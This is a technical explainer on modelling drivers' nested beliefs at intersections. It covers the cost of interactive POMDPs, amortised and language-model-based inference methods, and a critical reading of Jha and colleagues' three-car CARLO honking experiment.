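Perhaps Green doesn't need nested beliefs and could simply honk if the other driver's view is blocked. The table compares this rule with a planner that uses nested beliefs.

| Situation | Simple rule | Nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Green is partly in Red's lane and a building blocks Red's view | Honk | Honk |
| Green is partly in Red's lane, and Red has a clear view but hasn't looked | Stay silent | Honk |
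| A building blocks Red's view, but Green is waiting well back from Red's lane | Honk | Stay silent |
| A van has just blocked Red's view, but Red saw Green earlier and is braking | Honk | Stay silent |

The rule fails in the running example, shown in the second row. A car following it would also honk constantly. Kahn and colleagues' method generated 105,914 scenes in which one vehicle hid another, and only 80 of them, about one in 1,300, led to a collision. Most of those scenes came from adding vehicles, so this isn't the rate on real streets, but a blocked view is still a weak sign of danger.

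A better rule is to honk if another car is on course to hit yours and isn't slowing down. This rule matches nested beliefs in all four rows and needs only positions and speeds. A planner using it has to wait until Red should have braked, while one that knows a wall blocked Red's view can honk sooner. It also honks at drivers who have seen Green and don't intend to yield. These are small disadvantages, so for the horn alone the objection mostly holds.

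Rules have more trouble with the decision to go. Suppose Red brakes for a cyclist further along the road, and Green follows the rule "go if the other car is slowing down". Green pulls out, the cyclist clears the road, and Red speeds up again without having seen Green. A planner with nested beliefs could attribute the braking to the cyclist and treat it as little evidence that Red has seen Green.

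A cautious rule would avoid this crash too. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes fixed rules under which a car plans for the worst reasonable case, so it doesn't have to plan for a hidden car approaching at a speed the rules define as unreasonable. It also has to allow for other cars that may not fully see it. Under rules like these, Green would never rely on Red having seen it, so it wouldn't have to estimate the probability that Red had.

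Nested beliefs are therefore worth modelling only if they let Green go sooner when Red has seen it, or help predict what other people will do. A rule for Green's own driving doesn't help predict other drivers unless they follow it too. Jha and colleagues didn't include such a rule among the methods they compared.

### What each level costs

In a level-k model, all the drivers see the same situation, so one plan per car per level is enough. Under partial observation, the best plan depends on what a driver believes. Green doesn't know what Red believes, so Green has to work out a separate plan for every belief Red might hold.

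Each further level multiplies this work. To test one hypothesis about Green, the observer has to predict what Green would do, which depends on Green's belief about Red. That belief is a set of hypotheses, and the observer has to compute a plan for Red under each one. With 100 hypotheses at each level, Green has to solve 100 planning problems for Red, the observer has to solve about 100 × 100 = 10,000, and someone predicting the observer would have to solve about a million.

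If there are at most M possible models at each level, solving a level-ℓ I-POMDP takes on the order of M^ℓ ordinary POMDPs, according to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. Their *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2009) describes an approximate method that keeps N hypotheses at each level and tracks K other agents. This method needs on the order of (KN)^ℓ models. With 100 hypotheses per level and two levels, going from one other driver to two raises the number of models from about 10,000 to 40,000.

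That method, the interactive particle filter, works like Hamlet and Crane's program but repeats itself inside every hypothesis. For each hypothesis, it solves the other agent's planning problem, picks an action and moves the world forward. It then updates the other agent's belief for each observation that agent might have made, which at level 2 means running another particle filter. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz timed a single belief update on two small problems, the tiger game and a machine maintenance problem.

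| Problem | Hypotheses per level | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger game | 500 | 0.15 seconds | 2 minutes 23 seconds |
| Tiger game | 1,000 | 0.33 seconds | 11 minutes 41 seconds |
| Machine maintenance | 500 | 0.45 seconds | 1 minute 38 seconds |
| Machine maintenance | 1,000 | 0.93 seconds | 8 minutes 27 seconds |

In the tiger game with 500 hypotheses, level 2 took nearly 1,000 times as long as level 1. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly doubled the time at level 1 but multiplied it by about five at level 2. Level 2 also needed many more hypotheses to be equally accurate.

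The experiments ran on a 1.7 GHz Pentium IV, and modern computers are far faster. But a computer 1,000 times as fast would still take a minute or more on the tiger game at level 3 with 500 hypotheses, and that game has only two physical states. Cars in Tian and colleagues' simulator make a decision every quarter of a second.

Planning further ahead also multiplies the computation, because each extra step has to cover every action Green might take and everything it might then observe. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012) notes that the computation grows exponentially with the planning horizon, the complexity of the state and the depth of nesting.

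An agent that reasons at any finite level ℓ can fail to predict one that reasons more deeply. Unlimited nesting isn't computable, since each agent would have to model the other's model of itself. In practice there may be little reason to go very deep. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes experiments in which artificial agents played repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiated with each other. Reasoning beyond level 2 brought them no significant benefit.

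### Nested reasoning at a 7×7 intersection

Hoang and Low avoid most of this computation by assuming that everyone can see everything. Their nested MDP uses the mixture of lower levels from the cognitive hierarchy model, and gives each lower level the same probability unless there is reason to prefer some. Because there are no beliefs to track, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels and the number of steps planned ahead.

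They tested it on an intersection drawn as a 7×7 grid. A self-driving car starts at the bottom and travels north, and a car with a simulated human driver starts on the left and travels east, much like Green and Red except that neither turns. At each step a car can slow down, move forward, move fast or move diagonally to either side. The cars' positions and speeds combine to give more than 18,000 states.

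Each version of the self-driving car drove through the intersection 800 times. Its score combined crashes and delay:

average cost = 100 × (share of runs with an accident) + (average number of actions ÷ 3 − 1)

Crossing takes at least three actions. Levels 1 and 2 both had lower (better) average scores than level 0, an ordinary planner that treats the other car as noise. The score combines crashes and delay, so a car that saved three actions per crossing could crash once more in every 100 runs without its score getting worse.

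The simulated human driver was also easy for this method to predict. At each step, the driver estimated how likely each action was to cause an accident at the next step, assuming that the self-driving car was moving at random, and usually chose one of the safest. This is close to how a level-0 driver behaves in a nested MDP, which is the behaviour a level-1 car expects. Hoang and Low conclude that their method works when the other driver is rational in this sense. The test included no distracted drivers or blocked views. A car using a nested MDP would expect Red to avoid Green, so it could pull out in front of Red.

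Hoang and Low also built a version for partial observation, I-POMDP Lite, in which the planner is uncertain about the state but assumes that the other agent sees all of it. They compared it with a level-1 I-POMDP in a small zero-sum game against two opponents. One saw only part of the state, as the I-POMDP assumed, and the other saw all of it, as I-POMDP Lite assumed.

| Planner | Steps planned ahead | Average reward against the opponent who saw part | Average reward against the opponent who saw everything | Planning time |
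|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | 2 | 13.3 | −37.9 | 177 seconds |
| I-POMDP | 3 | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory | Over 10 hours |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.4 | 24.7 | 24 seconds |

Because it could plan much further ahead, I-POMDP Lite did better than the I-POMDP even against the opponent that the I-POMDP had modelled correctly. Hoang and Low prove that its loss of reward grows at most in proportion to its error in predicting the other agent's actions. They add that overestimating what the opponent can see makes I-POMDP Lite more robust.

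At an intersection, Red is dangerous because Red knows less than Green might assume, whereas in a competitive game an opponent who knows more is more dangerous. I-POMDP Lite is fast because it leaves out Red's belief, which Green needs to know before pulling out. The alternative is to keep that belief and test fewer hypotheses about it, for example by training a neural network to suggest the likely ones.

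## Making nested inference fast enough

Jha and colleagues train neural networks to generate hypotheses about the other driver, then use a planner to evaluate each one. This is amortised inference, in which much of the computation is done once, during training, and every later inference benefits from it.

### Training one level at a time

A recognition network takes what one driver has seen and done so far and gives a probability to each possible value of something hidden. One network covers the physical state, meaning where the cars are and how they are moving. The others cover goals, with a separate network for each level. For driving, the training runs in this order:

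1. Simulate level-0 drivers, and train the state network to work out where all the cars are from one driver's partial view.
2. Simulate level-0 drivers who use the state network, and train the level-1 goal network to infer their goals from their movements.
3. Simulate level-1 drivers, who use the level-1 goal network to guess where others are going, and train the level-2 goal network on their movements.

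The third step would be very slow if every simulated driver had to do exact inference about the others. Using the earlier networks instead reduces the computation needed to generate the training data. All levels share the state network, so each extra level needs only one more network.

Training tries to bring the network's probabilities, q, close to the exact answer, p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap:

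KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over every hypothesis h of p(h) × log(p(h) ÷ q(h))

The divergence is zero when the two match, and is largest when q gives almost no probability to something likely. Suppose the exact probability that Red is unaware of Green is 0.8. The divergence is 0.19 if the network estimates 0.5, 0.43 if it estimates 0.99, and 3.19 if it estimates 0.01. This penalty suits a network that suggests hypotheses, because the planner can reject a bad suggestion but can't consider a hypothesis that the network leaves out.

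The network can be trained to minimise the divergence without the exact answer, which takes a long time to compute. The simulator sets the hidden facts before it produces any movement, so the training data already contain them. Averaged over many simulated drives, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the log of the probability that the network gives to those facts.

### Proposing and weighing

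Suppose the observer on the pavement wants to predict what Green will do next. Each of the observer's hypotheses is a level-2 interactive state: the cars' positions and speeds, Green's goal, and Green's belief about Red. Jha and colleagues build up a hypothesis one time step at a time, and split each step into three factors:

q_ℓ(whole history) = the product over every step t of q_ℓ(step t | …)

q_ℓ(step t | …) = q(bⱼ | …) × q(s | …) × q_ℓ(gⱼ | …)

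Here i is the observer, j is Green and ℓ is the observer's level. The physical state is s, gⱼ is Green's goal, and bⱼ is Green's belief at level ℓ−1. The dots stand for everything the observer has seen and done so far and the hypothesis about the previous step. The factor for the physical state has no ℓ because all levels share the same network for it.

Once a hypothesis includes the cars' positions, the program can work out what Green would have seen and update Green's belief bⱼ from that, so no network proposes bⱼ directly. The update repeats the same procedure one level down, with the state network proposing where Green thinks the cars are and the level-1 goal network proposing where Green thinks Red is going.

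Each hypothesis then gets an importance weight:

w = (the sum over aⱼ of P(s | aᵢ, aⱼ) × πⱼ(aⱼ | bⱼ, gⱼ)) ÷ (q(s | oᵢ, aᵢ) × q_ℓ(gⱼ | oᵢ, aᵢ))

In this formula, s, bⱼ and the actions cover the whole history so far. The observer's observations and actions are oᵢ and aᵢ, and aⱼ is one sequence of actions that Green might have taken. P(s | aᵢ, aⱼ) is the probability that aᵢ and aⱼ would have moved the cars in the hypothesized way. The policy πⱼ comes from the planner and gives the probability that a driver with the hypothesized belief and goal would have chosen aⱼ.

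The denominator is the probability that the networks propose this hypothesis. Hypotheses they favour turn up often, so each copy has to count for less. Green's belief is missing from the denominator because the model and the proposal compute it in the same way, so the two probabilities cancel. The prior over goals is missing too, which makes no difference if every goal starts out equally likely.

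An ordinary particle filter carries its hypotheses from one step to the next. Jha and colleagues instead draw a new set at every step, using the full history. They found that this works better because the networks' suggestions improve greatly with more history. When Red is still far from the intersection, its movement reveals little about its goal, so a small set of early guesses may leave out the right one. A filter that treats the goal as fixed can't add it later.

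Restarting inference at every step takes more computation than filtering. After 20 steps, the program has run 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds of proposals for each hypothesis, whereas a filter would have run 20. The number of hypotheses still multiplies with each level, but from a smaller base. With ten per level, there are about 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3.

### Helping or hindering

The first test was Construction, a game on a 20×20 grid with ten coloured blocks. Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but has to work out from her movements which blocks she wants. Ten blocks make 45 pairs, so with Bob's two possible goals there are 90 joint hypotheses. After each step, an observer judges whether Bob is helping or hindering. Alice doesn't model Bob, so she is at level 0, which puts Bob at level 1 and the observer at level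 2.

Everyone can see the whole grid, so only the goals are hidden. The method uses its level-1 network to propose goals for Alice and always checks both of Bob's possible goals.

Over 100 simulated episodes, the method was about as accurate with six hypotheses as exact inference with all 90. Accuracy was much lower when Jha and colleagues replaced the network with random proposals. Using more than six hypotheses hardly changed the accuracy but brought the probabilities closer to those of exact inference, which matters for a planner that must weigh small risks.

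In one episode, Alice wants to put the yellow and teal blocks together. Bob moves to intercept her, which looks like hindering. The method's estimate becomes less certain when he picks up a block, because he could be bringing it to her or taking it away. The estimate becomes more certain again once he stops her from reaching the second block.

The test favours the method, because the simulated Alice and Bob choose their moves by the same model that it uses to score hypotheses.

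### Why a poor guesser can propose well

The network that suggests Alice's goals is right only about 17 per cent of the time, but a random guess among 45 goals would be right 2 per cent of the time. The table uses invented numbers to show how the weights can make up for a poor network. In this example, the network gives the highest probability to a wrong goal and only 0.15 to the true one. The program draws 20 guesses, and the numbers are chosen so that the draws match the network's probabilities exactly.

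| Alice's goal | Network's probability | Times drawn | Chance of Alice's moves under this goal | Weight of each draw | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow and red | 0.40 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Yellow and teal (true) | 0.15 | 3 | 0.40 | 2.67 | 78% |
| Yellow and blue | 0.25 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| The other 42 goals | 0.20 in total | 4 | 0.001 each | 0.21 | 8% |

The network only has to include the true goal in the list, because the planner evaluates the candidates. If the network gives the true goal a probability of 0.17, ten draws will include it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for ten random draws.

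This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the success with six hypotheses. Since the method checks both of Bob's possible goals, six hypotheses include only three guesses at Alice's goal, and three draws would include the true one only 43 per cent of the time. The method probably still works because the question is about Bob. If he carries the yellow block away from Alice, he is hindering her whether she wants it next to the teal block or the red one.

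Inference can still fail if the proposer is poor, because weighting cannot recover a hypothesis that the program never draws. A network used as the proposer is likely to miss situations that were rare or absent in its simulated training data.

### Particle filters and end-to-end networks

The interactive particle filter of Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also keeps explicit beliefs and needs no training. But it proposes hypotheses without using the latest observation, so many don't fit that observation and the filter needs a large number of them.

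Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also reduce the computation needed for planning by considering only a random sample of the observations that might follow each action. The recognition networks don't speed up planning. In Construction, Jha and colleagues could plan with a simple breadth-first search, which finds the shortest sequence of moves.

End-to-end networks remove the hypotheses and the planner. ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns to map a record of actions directly to an answer. Jha and colleagues trained a version to say whether Bob was helping. Its accuracy rose more slowly during an episode than their own method's and levelled off at a lower level. They say this is because ToMnet neither tests hypotheses by planning nor represents how Bob infers Alice's goal.

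IPOMDP-net, which Han and Gmytrasiewicz introduced in 2019, imitates the nested belief update inside a neural network's hidden state. According to Jha and colleagues, it can generate actions for an agent with a given goal, but it can't infer a goal from actions or estimate its uncertainty. They did not include it in their tests.

### Hypotheses from language models

A language model can suggest hypotheses without training on simulated drives. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has 900 multiple-choice questions about pairs of people in a simulated home. One is about whether Jessica meant to mislead Kevin when she sent him to a cabinet that didn't contain the magazine he wanted.

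The LIMP method uses the language model GPT-4o to turn each answer into a hypothesis that specifies what the person believes about the home, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. GPT-4o then estimates how likely each of the person's actions and remarks would be under each hypothesis, and LIMP multiplies the estimates as in Bayes' rule.

LIMP answered 76.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 93.5 per cent for people. GPT-4o scored 50.6 per cent when it answered directly and 53.2 per cent when also given a correct list of the actions, so misreading the videos wasn't its main problem. Shi and colleagues suggest that it is easier for a language model to write a lie for somebody who wants to mislead than to recognise one.

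LIMP drops part of the nesting by giving GPT-4o the record of what both people have done and said, rather than computing what one believes about the other's belief. The questions also make it easy to propose hypotheses, because the right one is always among three options, whereas Green isn't given such a list.

In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes the hypotheses, so they no longer have to be listed in advance. It discards the unlikely ones and estimates each probability, and ordinary arithmetic combines the probabilities. The method also chooses which hidden facts to include. It starts with the smallest model that could answer the question, then adds a goal, a belief or an earlier moment if the answer is too uncertain.

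In one test story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker secretly swaps it for almond milk. AutoToM's first model gives even odds on which milk Noor thinks is in the pitcher. After AutoToM extends the model, the probability of oat milk, the correct answer, is 0.9.

AutoToM averaged 82.4 per cent on five sets of questions, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it uses, and 74.2 per cent for the best reasoning model tested. In the food-truck experiment by Baker and colleagues, AutoToM's estimates of the student's beliefs correlated with people's judgements at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o's.

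But a reasoning model without any explicit Bayesian step scored slightly higher than AutoToM on the two sets that require reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. It scored 82.6 per cent against 81.4 on MuMA-ToM, and 75.0 against 72.5 on Hi-ToM. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the added structure still helps current ones.

Speed is a bigger obstacle on the road. Zhang and colleagues left reasoning models out of a test with a simulated household assistant because the models took more than a minute per step, and they list reducing AutoToM's computation as a goal. AutoToM also stops extending its model once its confidence in an answer is high enough, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, it might stop at a model in which Red has certainly seen Green, without adding the wall that hid Green from Red.

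### Putting the nesting into the training

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses nested agents for training but does no explicit nested inference afterwards. A level-1 agent learns to work with several level-0 partners with fixed policies, and a level-2 agent then learns to work with several fixed level-1 partners. A neural network compresses the interaction so far into a latent state, a list of numbers that the agent uses to choose its next action, so there are no hypotheses to check after training.

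The tests of NestRL used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking. The agent succeeded 82 per cent of the time with unfamiliar level-1 partners, which adapted to its behaviour, compared with 63 per cent for the same network trained only with level-0 partners. Nested training also improved all five rival designs, and three of them then outperformed NestRL's own. In a study with 25 people, teams completed a dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE, the strongest rival under its usual training.

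The agents took roles similar to those in the go-or-yield game. Level-1 agents usually waited for their partner to choose a recipe, and level-2 agents usually chose first.

NestRL's nesting is closer to level-k reasoning than to Green's problem, and its training resembles the training Li used for highway drivers. The NestRL agent has to infer which recipe its partner favours and how the partner will adapt. The test included no partner with a false belief like Red's, and Biswas and colleagues leave to future work the cases in which the human has private information.

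It may be possible to learn beliefs from data and still read them. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) criticise amortised methods such as that of Jha and colleagues for relying on hand-specified belief structures. They also argue that language-model methods such as AutoToM treat beliefs as static and independent.

Their own model represents a person's mind as a set of linked yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger". It learns from records of disaster evacuations how those beliefs change and how they strengthen or weaken one another, without labels for what anybody believed. A driver's beliefs that "the road is empty" and "nobody will pull out" might be linked in the same way. But the model represents only one person's beliefs about a disaster, so it would need another layer to represent what Green thinks Red believes.

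### Tracing a wrong prediction

Explicit beliefs are most useful after a mistake. Suppose the observer predicts that Green will wait quietly, and Green honks. With the method of Jha and colleagues, an engineer can look through the hypotheses and distinguish three causes:

- The networks never proposed that Green thinks Red is unaware, so the method needs better training data or more hypotheses.
- The networks proposed it, but the planner gave Green too low a chance of honking in that state of mind, so the planner is wrong.
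- The hypothesis and the planner were both right, but the observer had seen too little to favour that hypothesis.

The engineer can also run exact inference afterwards, when time no longer matters, to see what the short list left out. Except for the particle filter, the other methods allow less of this checking.

| Method | What an engineer can read | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive particle filter | Every hypothesis and its weight, at every level | Little, but the method is slow |
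| Amortised I-POMDP | The same, for the few hypotheses proposed | Whether the networks left out something important, unless exact inference is feasible |
| ToMnet | The answer | Why it gave that answer |
| IPOMDP-net | The actions it generates | The goals and beliefs behind them |
| LIMP | A written hypothesis for each answer | Where the language model's probabilities come from, and any belief about a belief |
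| AutoToM | The hypotheses, the chosen model and each probability | Where the language model's probabilities come from |
| NestRL | The agent's actions, and the partners it trained with | What the latent state represents at any moment |

A belief that an engineer can read may still be false. If the model assumes that drivers notice everything in plain view, it will list Red as aware of Green as soon as the wall ends, even if Red hasn't noticed Green. The engineer could at least find that assumption and change it.

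## The three-car experiment in the CARLO simulator

After the block game with Alice and Bob, Jha and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic. Three cars meet at an intersection, each driver sees only part of the scene, and an outside observer has to predict what each driver will do next. The observer has to infer the drivers' beliefs as well as their goals, whereas in the block game only the goals were hidden.

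### A low-budget version of CARLA

The cars drive in CARLO ("CARLA – Low Budget"), a simulator that Cao and colleagues built for their 2020 work on aggressive and timid driving. In the README, which Hacklines' *CARLO* reproduces, the developers call it "definitely less realistic" than CARLA but easier to use and much lighter to run. CARLO shows the road from above as a flat diagram with cars, pedestrians and buildings. A program can advance it one step at a time, so there is as much time as needed between steps to update every driver's belief.

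Drivers in CARLO receive numbers instead of pictures. In Cao and colleagues' study, the car under test received its own position and speed, and those of the other car with some random error added. If something blocked the view, the observation left the other car out. In one scenario, a building hides a car coming from the side. In another, the car under test is about to turn left and a truck hides an oncoming car. When the observation includes no second car, the road may be empty or a car may be hidden, and the driver has to allow for both.

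The physics is simple too. The 2020 paper describes a point-mass model, which treats a car as a dot. The README describes a bicycle model, and the point-mass equations are still in the code but switched off. A bicycle model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, so how tightly a car turns depends on its steering angle and the distance between its axles. CARLO can check whether two objects have collided but doesn't simulate what happens afterwards, so it can be used to count crashes but not to judge how bad they would be.

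CARLO's simplicity allows many more runs. Cao and colleagues collected 80,000 episodes of each driving style in CARLO and 100 of each in CARLA, where the program also had to find the other car in camera images. They recorded a real person driving aggressively and timidly only in CARLA, because it looks and handles more like real driving.

People can also drive in CARLO, with a keyboard or a steering wheel. In *Problem Set 3* (2024), from a Stanford course on robot autonomy, students use it to infer a driver's goal at an intersection. They first train a network for each goal (left, straight on and right) on recorded demonstrations, to give a probability distribution over steering and throttle in any situation. Then they drive the car five times towards each goal while the program applies Bayes' rule, starting with equal probabilities, and they count how often it identifies the right goal.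 Like GRIT's decision trees, the networks supply likelihoods learned from driving. But the observed car meets no traffic, so the program doesn't need to consider what any driver is aware of.

### Known minds or real traffic

To test whether a program infers beliefs correctly, an experimenter has to control what each driver can see, know what each driver wants and believes, and be able to repeat the encounter easily. CARLO makes this possible when the drivers are programs, because the experimenter assigns their goals and can read each driver's beliefs from its program. Other simulators are more realistic but meet these requirements less fully.

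| Simulator | What a driver observes | Where a driver's goal comes from | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Positions and speeds of cars that nothing hides | The experimenter | 80,000 episodes per driving style |
| CARLA | Camera images and other sensor readings | Points along a route | 100 episodes per driving style, in the same study |
| Nocturne | Whatever is in a 120-degree cone reaching 80 metres and not hidden by another road user | Where a recorded driver ended up | Over 2,000 steps a second |
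| GPUDrive | Everything within a set radius, a laser scan, or a narrower human-like cone | Where a recorded driver ended up | Over a million steps a second |

CARLA adds three-dimensional streets, cameras and control over the conditions. A program that reads camera images can fail to detect a car, so a study of beliefs would have to separate detection mistakes from reasoning mistakes. *FLUIDS*, by Zhao, Cui and colleagues, describes a lightweight simulator for urban intersections that is closer to CARLO and gives drivers either a bird's-eye image or a simplified laser scan.

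Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) built *Nocturne* to support research on theory of mind among drivers with partial views. Its drivers choose when to turn their heads, by up to 90 degrees either way, so they can miss a car that nothing is hiding by not looking toward it, as Red does. In Cao and colleagues' study, CARLO's rule is that a driver sees every car that nothing blocks, which can't produce that mistake.

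In Nocturne, only things that can move block a view, so the building between Green and Red would hide nothing. This rule still covers most real cases, since Choi found that the obstruction in intersection crashes was usually another vehicle. Nocturne also represents vehicles as flat rectangles, so drivers can't see over a bonnet, and vehicles hide somewhat more than they would on a real street.

*GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar human-like cone and runs much faster by simulating many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor. It also supplies simulated drivers trained by reinforcement learning, which reached their goals 95 per cent of the time on 1,000 training scenes. The paper describes these drivers as extremely aggressive.

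Both simulators load recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, so the cars start where real cars were. But the recordings come from the sensors of a single Waymo vehicle and omit any car those sensors missed, so a recorded driver may have braked for a car that isn't in the data. The recordings also show only how people moved, not which cars they had noticed. In Nocturne, a program may use only the first second of a scene as context. If Red had looked towards Green two seconds earlier, the program would have no record of it.

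Jha and colleagues used programs as drivers instead of studying real driving by people, whose beliefs are unknown. The programs' beliefs are on record, but their driving is artificial. Most of the experiment's strengths and weaknesses follow from this choice.

### Three cars and an observer

At the start of an episode, each driver gets a random goal of turning left, going straight on or turning right. At every step, a driver accelerates, brakes, rotates left, rotates right or honks. Drivers can't see cars outside their field of view or behind a building or another car.

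A driver's belief has 16 places, for the two cars nearest the intersection in each of eight lanes. For each place, the belief includes whether a car is there and, if so, its position, heading and speed. Red is unaware of Green if Red's belief marks Green's place as empty.

All the drivers use the same two-stage planner. It first chooses whether to move, stop or signal danger, and then chooses an action. To move, it accelerates or rotates, whichever follows the shortest path to the goal. To stop, it brakes, and to signal danger, it honks. A driver therefore can't honk and brake in the same step the way a real driver would. The planner also has no setting for driving style, so the observer never has to distinguish a driver who hasn't seen a car from a bolder one who has.

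A driver should honk when they infer that another driver hasn't noticed a nearby car and a crash is possible. As Jha and colleagues word the rule, the honk can come from a car other than the unnoticed one, so the third driver might warn Red about Green.

The simulated drivers are at level 1 in I-POMDP terms because they infer each other's goals and beliefs. The observer, which has to predict the drivers, is at level 2. It uses its weighted hypotheses to calculate the probability that a given driver will take each of the five actions.

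The test consisted of 100 episodes with three cars, the same number of cars as in all the training data. This is a small test for the simulator, which produced 80,000 episodes per style in Cao and colleagues' study. Presumably the episodes ran slowly because the drivers had to infer each other's goals and beliefs as they drove.

### Nine hypotheses instead of 72

Exact inference in this test checks 72 hypotheses. Jha and colleagues derive that number in their supplement. The three drivers' goals make only 27 combinations, so the hypotheses must differ in something else, such as what the drivers know. Positions and speeds can take any value within a range, so 72 hypotheses can't cover them all. "Exact" therefore means that the program checks every hypothesis on a finite list that already simplifies the situation.

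With nine hypotheses, an eighth of the list, their method predicted the drivers' actions about as accurately as exact inference did. They show the accuracies as curves and give no percentages in the text. The method did significantly better than a version with random proposals in place of the networks, and significantly better than ToMnet, the end-to-end network from the block game, which this time learned to predict each car's next action directly.

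Random proposals unsurprisingly did badly, because nine random draws from 72 hypotheses include the true one only 12 per cent of the time. The networks would need to propose the true hypothesis on only about 23 per cent of draws for nine draws to include it 90 per cent of the time.

The number of hypotheses falls eightfold, but the paper doesn't convert this reduction into seconds, the measure that would matter for a car on the road.

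ToMnet's accuracy fell sharply as the episodes went on, while the other methods' accuracy did not. Jha and colleagues explain that the cars are closer together late in an episode and have to coordinate, so predicting one driver requires working out what that driver thinks of the others. This is plausible, because a car still far from the intersection mostly keeps driving towards it, which almost any predictor could guess. The later steps are the informative ones, and an average over the whole episode would understate how much the methods differ in those steps.

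For the same reason, the comparison needed a much simpler predictor that assumes each driver will repeat their last action. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later, so this predictor might do well on average without modeling drivers' goals or beliefs. Unless it is included, readers can't tell from the curves how much of the accuracy is easy to get.

### The honk

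Green and Red take their names and goals from an episode that Jha and colleagues describe as typical. Green wants to turn left and Red is going straight on. Using nine hypotheses, the observer predicted that Green would honk, and Green did. The prediction depends on this chain:

1. Green's goal is to turn left, across Red's path.
2. Green can see Red and has inferred that Red wants to go straight on.
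3. Green has also inferred that Red doesn't know Green is there.
4. A driver with that goal and those beliefs would signal danger.

Step 2 is a claim about Green's mind, and step 3 is a claim about Green's view of Red's mind. An observer who got step 3 wrong and thought Green expected Red to yield would predict that Green would turn.

ToMnet never predicted a honk correctly. Jha and colleagues attribute this to its lack of robust nested reasoning. That explanation is plausible because a honk in their simulation almost directly reflects one driver's belief about another's awareness.

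But a network can also miss honks because they are rare. Suppose an episode has 40 steps, and two of the 120 actions to predict are honks. A network that never predicts a honk can still be right 98.3 per cent of the time if it gets every other action right. It therefore gains little in training by learning when drivers honk, particularly if the situations in which they honk look much like the moments just before. Giving honks extra weight in training, or showing the network many more of them, would test this explanation. ToMnet also dates from 2018, and a larger modern network might learn the pattern from positions and blocked views alone. The failure of this network, with this training, doesn't show that anticipating honks requires nested inference.

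Because honks are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a method predicts them, which matters most here. It would be more useful to know what share of the actual honks a method predicted, and what share of its predicted honks took place. Jha and colleagues report ToMnet's complete failure and describe one success of their own method in detail, but they don't say in the text how often their method succeeded overall or how often it predicted a honk that never came.

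### A fourth car and an inattentive driver

Jha and colleagues ran two more tests of 100 episodes each, without retraining the networks. One test had four cars, and the other had three, including one whose driver paid no attention to the other cars. Their method was still significantly better than ToMnet and random proposals in both tests.

The fourth car fits easily into the model, because a belief has room for 16 cars whether or not they exist. But it makes the inference harder, since the goals of three other drivers can combine in 27 ways, compared with nine for two drivers. One extra car is a modest test of whether the method would work at a busy intersection.

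The inattentive driver is the driver in the experiment most like Red, who has a clear view but hasn't looked. It is also the only kind of driver the model isn't designed for. The model derives a driver's belief from what was in that driver's view, so the belief includes any car in plain sight. Hamlet and Crane's program allowed for drivers who miss such a car.

It would help to know the accuracy for the inattentive driver alone, because two of the three drivers in each episode were normal. If a method were right 90 per cent of the time about the normal drivers and 60 per cent of the time about the inattentive one, its average would still be 80 per cent. The normal drivers matter too, because they have to notice that somebody isn't paying attention and decide whether to honk.

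The method's accuracy in this test dipped slightly when it used a quarter of the hypotheses instead of an eighth, but its probabilities moved closer to those of exact inference, as measured by a lower KL divergence. Jha and colleagues explain that using more hypotheses brings in more alternative explanations, which lowers the method's confidence.

| Driver's next action | Exact inference | With fewer hypotheses | With more hypotheses |
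|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Accelerate | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Honk | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence from exact inference | | 0.53 | 0.003 |

If this situation came up 100 times, the driver would brake in about 50 and accelerate in about 45. The predictor with fewer hypotheses always predicts braking and is right about 50 times, while the one with more hypotheses always predicts accelerating and scores lower, with about 45 correct. But the predictor with more hypotheses gives accelerating a probability of 0.49, compared with 0.08 from the other, which makes it much more useful for a car that has to plan for the other driver accelerating.

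### Drivers who reason like the predictor

The observer weighs hypotheses about the simulated cars using the same planner that drives them. Hamlet and Crane's experiment and the block game had the same feature. Because the assumed model is the one that produced the behaviour, no predictor with the same information can do better on average in this test than exact Bayesian inference.

An approximation with nine hypotheses came close to the ceiling, which is good evidence that the approximation works, but this doesn't show how high the ceiling would be for human drivers. People brake late, misjudge gaps, and differ in how much risk they will take. A predictor that assumes people plan like the simulated drivers would be wrong about them in ways that more hypotheses can't fix, because every hypothesis relies on the same wrong planner.

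The inattentive driver departs slightly from this arrangement by breaking one of the model's assumptions. Predicting drivers that somebody else built would be a larger departure. Kazemkhani and colleagues suggest testing new driving programs against their aggressive drivers, which those programs would not have encountered before, and an intention predictor could be tested on them too. Tian and colleagues' level-k cars are another option, although their design assumes that every driver sees everything.

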